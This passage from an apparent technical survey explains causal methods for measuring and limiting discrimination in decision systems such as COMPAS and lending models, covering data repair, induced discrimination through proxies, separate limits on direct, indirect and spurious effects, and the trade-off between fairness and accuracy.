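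The method can do this without knowing what the hidden causes are. When every recorded variable has a finite number of values, a hidden cause with a finite number of values can reproduce any pattern in the data, along with the effect in question. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values are enough for the hidden cause.

The paper applies the method to COMPAS, where the outcome is a risk score above 5 out of 10. It sets no tau, but its intervals can be judged at 0.05 in the same way as the bank's:

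| Effect on a high score | 95% interval | Rules out zero? | Position relative to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, direct | 0.033 to 0.451 | Yes | Open |
| Age, indirect | −0.111 to −0.035 | Yes | Open |
| Sex, indirect | −0.020 to 0.166 | No | Open |
| Race, spurious | 0.235 to 0.277 | Yes | Above |

If the program had treated defendants over 30 as under 30, with the same criminal record, the direct effect of age is that between 3 and 45 more in every 100 would have received a high score. This is evidence of a direct effect, but not of one above 0.05. The estimate would support a claim only if tau were below 0.033, and would clear the program only if tau were at least 0.451. For the opposite change, from under 30 to over 30, the paper reports an interval from −0.235 to 0.001, which just includes zero.

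Unlike Zhang, Wu and Wu's bounds, these intervals may exclude values that the data allow, because they cut off the most extreme 5 per cent. Some models fit the data equally well but imply different effects, and how often the method generates each model depends partly on its starting assumptions, so the values cut off may come from models that fit as well as the rest. The paper suggests using the lowest and highest values generated as an approximate worst case. This would be safer for clearing a system but would leave more verdicts open.

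The spurious effect of race is far above 0.05 and accounts for the whole 25-point racial gap. It would not lead to a claim of discrimination under Zhang, Wu and Wu's rule, because tau applies only to effects along directed paths. Rho and colleagues argue that it should still count as unfair, since a program might infer something like a defendant's postal code and use it against Black defendants.

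The direct and indirect effects of race have intervals from 0 to 0, so COMPAS would pass at any tau. These zeros come from the diagram, which has no directed path from race to the score. In analyses of COMPAS records, LD3 and PC both found a direct edge from race to the score. The 2025 method can combine several diagrams, but the paper uses only one for each protected attribute. Including a diagram with the disputed edge would probably have given a wider interval.

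## Bringing a decision system under the threshold

Suppose a bank plans to train a lending program on its past decisions, and an effect in those records is above tau. Zhang, Wu and Wu would repair the records before training, while Zhang and Bareinboim would leave them unchanged and limit what the program can learn from them.

### Repairing the records

The repair changes only the probabilities of the decision given its direct causes, so race, district and income keep their original distribution. Many such changes would bring the effects down to tau, and the algorithm chooses the one that stays closest to the original data. Let v stand for one combination of values of all the variables, P for the original distribution and P′ for the repaired one. The problem is then:

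Minimise Σ [P′(v) − P(v)]² over all v, subject to:

- direct effect ≤ tau, for each group
- indirect effect through the redlining attributes ≤ tau, for each group
- P′(approve) + P′(refuse) = 1 for every combination of the decision's causes, with neither probability negative

Each effect is a weighted sum of the decision's probabilities, so the limits on the effects are linear. The quantity to minimise is quadratic, and standard software solves such problems efficiently. The algorithm then generates a new dataset from P′.

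The smallest change to the data may not help the people who were worse off. Take the loan example without age, where the approval probability is 0.6 − 0.2w − 0.04x, and 20 per cent of white and 50 per cent of Black applicants live in marked-down districts (w = 1). With tau at 0.05, only the indirect effect of 0.06 is too large. It equals 0.3 times the difference in Black applicants' approval rates between the two kinds of district, so that difference has to shrink from 20 points to 16.7. The cheapest way to do this is to move the two rates towards each other:

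| | White applicants | Black applicants, before | Black applicants, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other districts | 60% | 56% | 54.3% |
| Marked-down districts | 40% | 36% | 37.7% |
| All | 56% | 46% | 46% |

The repaired data pass both tests, with a direct effect of 0.04 and an indirect effect of 0.05. But Black applicants as a group get no more loans than before, and the gap is still 10 points. A limit on the joint effect of the two paths would prevent this, because in this example the joint effect is the whole gap.

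If a recanting witness makes the indirect effect impossible to calculate, the algorithm deletes arrows instead. For example, if income affects which district people can afford, it deletes the arrows to the loan from postal code and from anything else that postal code influences. This removes the effect completely, even if it was already below tau.

On the Adult census data, with tau at 0.05, the repair reduces the indirect effect of sex from 0.175 to 0.049 and leaves a direct effect of 0.013. On the Dutch data, it reduces the direct effect from 0.220 to 0.050 and leaves the indirect effect at 0.001. The two effects that were too large stop at or just below the threshold because reducing them more would change the data more. Tau therefore determines how much discrimination remains after a repair, and in the Dutch data men keep a direct advantage of five percentage points.

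Other repair methods have settings that don't correspond to tau. A variant of the method in *CausalPre* (2025) mixes the original distribution with a fully repaired one, and the user chooses the repaired share, α. If the repair changed only the decision's probabilities, reducing an effect from 0.175 to 0.05 would require an α of about 0.71, while reducing one from 0.06 to 0.05 would require about 0.17.

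### From repaired records to a trained program

Zhang, Wu and Wu also test whether a program trained on repaired Adult data makes acceptable predictions for new people. They compare their repair with the disparate impact remover, which alters the other variables until they no longer reveal a person's sex, and with two methods that adjust the data locally, massaging and preferential sampling. The predictions come from a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier:

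| Method | Indirect effect, training data | Indirect effect, predictions | Direct effect, predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and Wu | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 80.54% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.050 | 0.167 | 0.005 | 81.47% |
| Local massaging | 0.288 | 0.271 | −0.124 | 76.81% |
| Local preferential sampling | 0.174 | 0.192 | −0.051 | 76.63% |

The disparate impact remover meets the threshold in the training data, but the effect more than triples in the predictions. A likely reason is that the classifier is trained on altered variables and then applied to unaltered ones. Zhang, Wu and Wu's repair avoids this mismatch, but its accuracy is 0.93 points lower than the remover's. They don't report the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original data, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy the repair loses in total.

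Zhang, Wu and Wu's 2016 preprint concludes that changing only the decision ensures that programs trained on the data won't discriminate. They later qualified this in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (2017), where they prove that a program can discriminate even if its training data contain no discrimination. They still recommend changing only the decision, but they add a second phase to deal with the classifier's own bias.

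A simple example of such a case uses the total effect of race, the measure in the 2017 paper. Suppose the repaired records show a 60 per cent approval rate for white applicants in every district. The rate for Black applicants is 80 per cent in half the districts and 40 per cent in the other half, so their overall rate is also 60 per cent. A program that always predicts the more likely decision will approve every white applicant but only half the Black applicants.

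Sampling error adds to the problem. The 2017 paper shows that the gap in a sample is within t of the true gap with a probability of more than 1 − 4exp(−n₀n₁t²/n), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups and n is their total. Guaranteeing a margin of five points with 95 per cent probability takes about 7,000 records, split equally between the groups. A trained program needs more records for the same guarantee, because training could have selected any of many classifiers. An auditor should therefore measure the gap in the program's predictions for new applicants rather than rely on a test of the training data.

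### Deleting the protected attribute

A simpler remedy is to delete race from the program's inputs. This removes the direct edge, but the program may then give more weight to variables associated with race. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra call this induced discrimination.

They imagine a clerk who sets interest rates by the rule β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's salary and z is race, with higher values for white applicants. The clerk ignores postal code, x₂. Suppose salary is unrelated to race, while postal code and race have correlation r. If a bank trains a linear model on the clerk's decisions but leaves out race, the model replaces z with the multiple of x₂ that best approximates it. When x₂ and z are on the same scale, that multiple is r·x₂, so the learned rule is β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂. The model therefore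 redlines, although the clerk discriminated directly by race.

How much of the direct effect becomes indirect depends on how well the other inputs predict race. In the loan example, if the two groups are the same size, 71 per cent of applicants from marked-down districts are Black, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere. A program that isn't given race learns a district penalty of 21.3 points instead of 20. The direct effect of 0.04 disappears, and the indirect effect rises only from 0.060 to 0.064. A program with hundreds of inputs might infer race almost perfectly, and most of the direct effect would then return through those inputs.

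An association between race and postal code is enough for induced discrimination, even without an arrow from race to postal code. If the association came from a common cause, Zhang, Wu and Wu's indirect effect would not measure this discrimination.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose keeping race during training and removing it afterwards. In the loan example, the bank trains a model with race as an input, then gives each applicant the average of the model's predictions across all races, weighted by each race's share of the population. The resulting rule is 0.58 − 0.2w, which restores the district penalty to 20 points. The indirect effect is still 0.06, so the program would fail at a tau of 0.05. To remove existing indirect discrimination, they first apply the same method to the variable that race unfairly influences, and then to the decision.

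In tests on COMPAS, German credit and Adult data, averaging removed the protected attribute's influence and kept the influence of the two variables most correlated with it about the same. Most competing methods left smaller gaps between groups, but they were less accurate and either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a correlated variable.

### Separate limits on error rates

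Zhang and Bareinboim's 2018 classifier controls mistakes, not approvals. Its starting point is the difference between two groups' error rates among people with the same true outcome, such as Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. They split this gap by applying their counterfactual effects to those people only:

- The direct part is the change in white defendants' error rate if the program took them for Black, with everything else about them the same.
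- The indirect part is the change if they had the prior convictions they would have had as Black defendants who did not reoffend.
- The spurious part is the difference that would remain between the groups if the program treated everyone as white and their convictions were what they would have been as white people.

As in the original explanation formula, the parts add up to the whole gap once some of them run in reverse. Training then means solving this problem:

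Minimise L(D, f) subject to |ERd| ≤ εd, |ERi| ≤ εi and |ERs| ≤ εs

L measures how badly the classifier f predicts the data D, and the three ER terms are the direct, indirect and spurious parts. Problems like this are hard to solve in general, but manageable if every input has a limited number of values or if the model combines the inputs into a score, as logistic regression does. With a score-based model, the limits apply to the average score instead of the decisions themselves.

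A simulation illustrates why separate limits matter. Zhang and Bareinboim compare an unrestricted classifier with one whose overall gap in false positives is half as large, and with one where they halve each part:

| Classifier | Overall gap | Direct | Indirect and spurious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.476 | 0.381 | −0.857 | 90.4% |
| Overall gap halved | −0.238 | 0.620 | −0.858 | 90.4% |
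| Each part halved | −0.238 | 0.191 | −0.430 | 90.1% |

The direct part works against the disadvantaged group, while the indirect and spurious parts work in its favour. When training limits only the overall gap, the indirect and spurious parts hardly change. The gap shrinks only because direct discrimination against the disadvantaged group rises by 0.239, which offsets more of the advantage from the other paths. Limiting the parts separately produces the same overall gap with half the original direct effect, and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points.

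The accuracy figures deserve some caution, because the equations Zhang and Bareinboim publish for this simulation can't have produced them. In those equations, the true outcome is unrelated to group, the groups are equal in size, and 82 per cent of people have the outcome that makes a false positive possible. A gap of 0.476 would then mean that at least 19 per cent of predictions were wrong, but the reported error is below 10 per cent.

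A second simulation compares the separate limits with a limit on the total causal effect. When the total was limited to 0.06, the classifier had a direct effect of −0.102 and an indirect effect of 0.096, which almost cancel. When the direct effect was limited to 0.01 and the indirect effect to 0.05, they were 0.010 and 0.048. Separate limits prevent large effects from going undetected because they cancel, though the smaller effects they allow can still add up, as they can under tau.

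### The COMPAS classifier

Zhang and Bareinboim also train classifiers to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, with epsilon at 0.01 for the direct part:

| Inputs | Restriction | Overall gap | Direct part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, demographics, convictions | None | −0.077 | Not estimated | 74.6% |
| Race, demographics, convictions | Overall gap ≤ 0.01 | −0.005 | Not estimated | 73.7% |
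| Race, demographics | Direct part ≤ 0.01 | Not stated | −0.001 | 72.1% |

They drop prior convictions because their estimation formula doesn't cover a classifier that uses them. Convictions help predict reoffending, so selecting the defendants who did not reoffend also selects for fewer convictions, and the formula can't separate this selection from the influence of race. Without convictions, the direct part was −0.066 for an unrestricted classifier and 0.015, still more than epsilon allows, for one with a limit on the overall gap.

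The final classifier is 2.5 points less accurate than the unrestricted one, but an unknown share of that loss comes from dropping convictions rather than from the limit. Dropping them also seems unnecessary for this particular limit. The direct part concerns white defendants who did not reoffend, with their actual convictions. Those convictions are in the file, so one can run the classifier on these defendants twice, changing only the race field, and compare the results. The indirect and spurious parts require the formula because they involve the convictions people would have had if they had been of another race.

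### The cost in accuracy

Restricting a program can't improve its best possible fit to the data and may make it less accurate. The size of any loss matters in law, because a business necessity defence can depend on whether a less discriminatory practice would work equally well. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure the loss separately for each kind of path. They train a predictor with no restrictions, remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects one at a time, and record how much the prediction error grows at each step. The result depends on the order of removal, so they average over all six orders. Dividing the reduction in the gap by the added error gives the fairness gained per unit of accuracy lost.

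In their linear example, removing a direct effect of size α adds α²/2 to the mean squared error. If the predictor can also shift everyone's prediction by the same amount, as ordinary regression can, removing the effect adds only α²/4 for two groups of equal size. If we extend the calculation to a tolerance, reducing the effect from α to tau adds (α − tau)²/4. For an effect of 0.2 and a tau of 0.05, this removes three quarters of the effect and adds 56 per cent of the error that removing all of it would add. Each further equal reduction adds more error than the one before, which gives a bank a financial reason to stop at tau but doesn't make the remaining effect fair.

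On real data, the indirect effect is usually the most expensive to remove. For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the program ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender:

| Data and path | Loss in AUROC | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, indirect | About 12% | 5% |
| COMPAS, spurious | 6% | 3% |
| COMPAS, direct | Negligible | Not stated |
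| Credit default, indirect | 5% | 1.5% |

On COMPAS, removing the spurious effect therefore reduces the gap slightly more relative to the predictive performance lost, although removing the indirect effect reduces the gap more overall. In the credit data, which concern sex and missed payments, the direct and spurious effects are already close to zero, so removing them has almost no effect on performance. In census data on sex and salary, removing the direct effect reduces the gap most relative to the performance lost. This is legally convenient, since direct discrimination is also the hardest to justify.

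Their training method looks for the weakest penalty at which tests on separate data no longer reject the hypothesis that the effects have their required values. With few records, these tests could miss a large effect, so it would be safer to require the whole confidence interval to lie within tau.

These ratios also depend on the diagram. Nagesh and colleagues calculated them for their 299 heart failure patients. With the expert's diagram, the ratio was positive for the indirect and spurious effects and negative for the direct effect. With the diagram learned by FCI, the spurious ratio was strongly negative and the other two were close to zero. The uncertainty was large, so these figures are a poor basis for deciding which path to restrict.

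Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that the accuracy lost by making a system fairer is partly an illusion, because researchers usually measure accuracy against biased records. They propose measuring it in a fair world, where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. A predictor that fits this world is both fair and accurate. Since nobody can observe such a world, they approximate it by transforming the data. In simulations and on American mortgage data, they found no conflict between fairness and accuracy after the transformation.

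This argument is convincing when the records contain past decisions. If a bank wrongly refused Black applicants, a program that would approve them is correcting the bank's errors, so its lower accuracy against the records is no loss. The argument is weaker when the records contain events, such as missed payments. Discrimination by employers may have lowered an applicant's income and made a default more likely, but the bank still loses money if she defaults. That cost is real, and someone must decide whether the bank, the applicant or the public should bear it.
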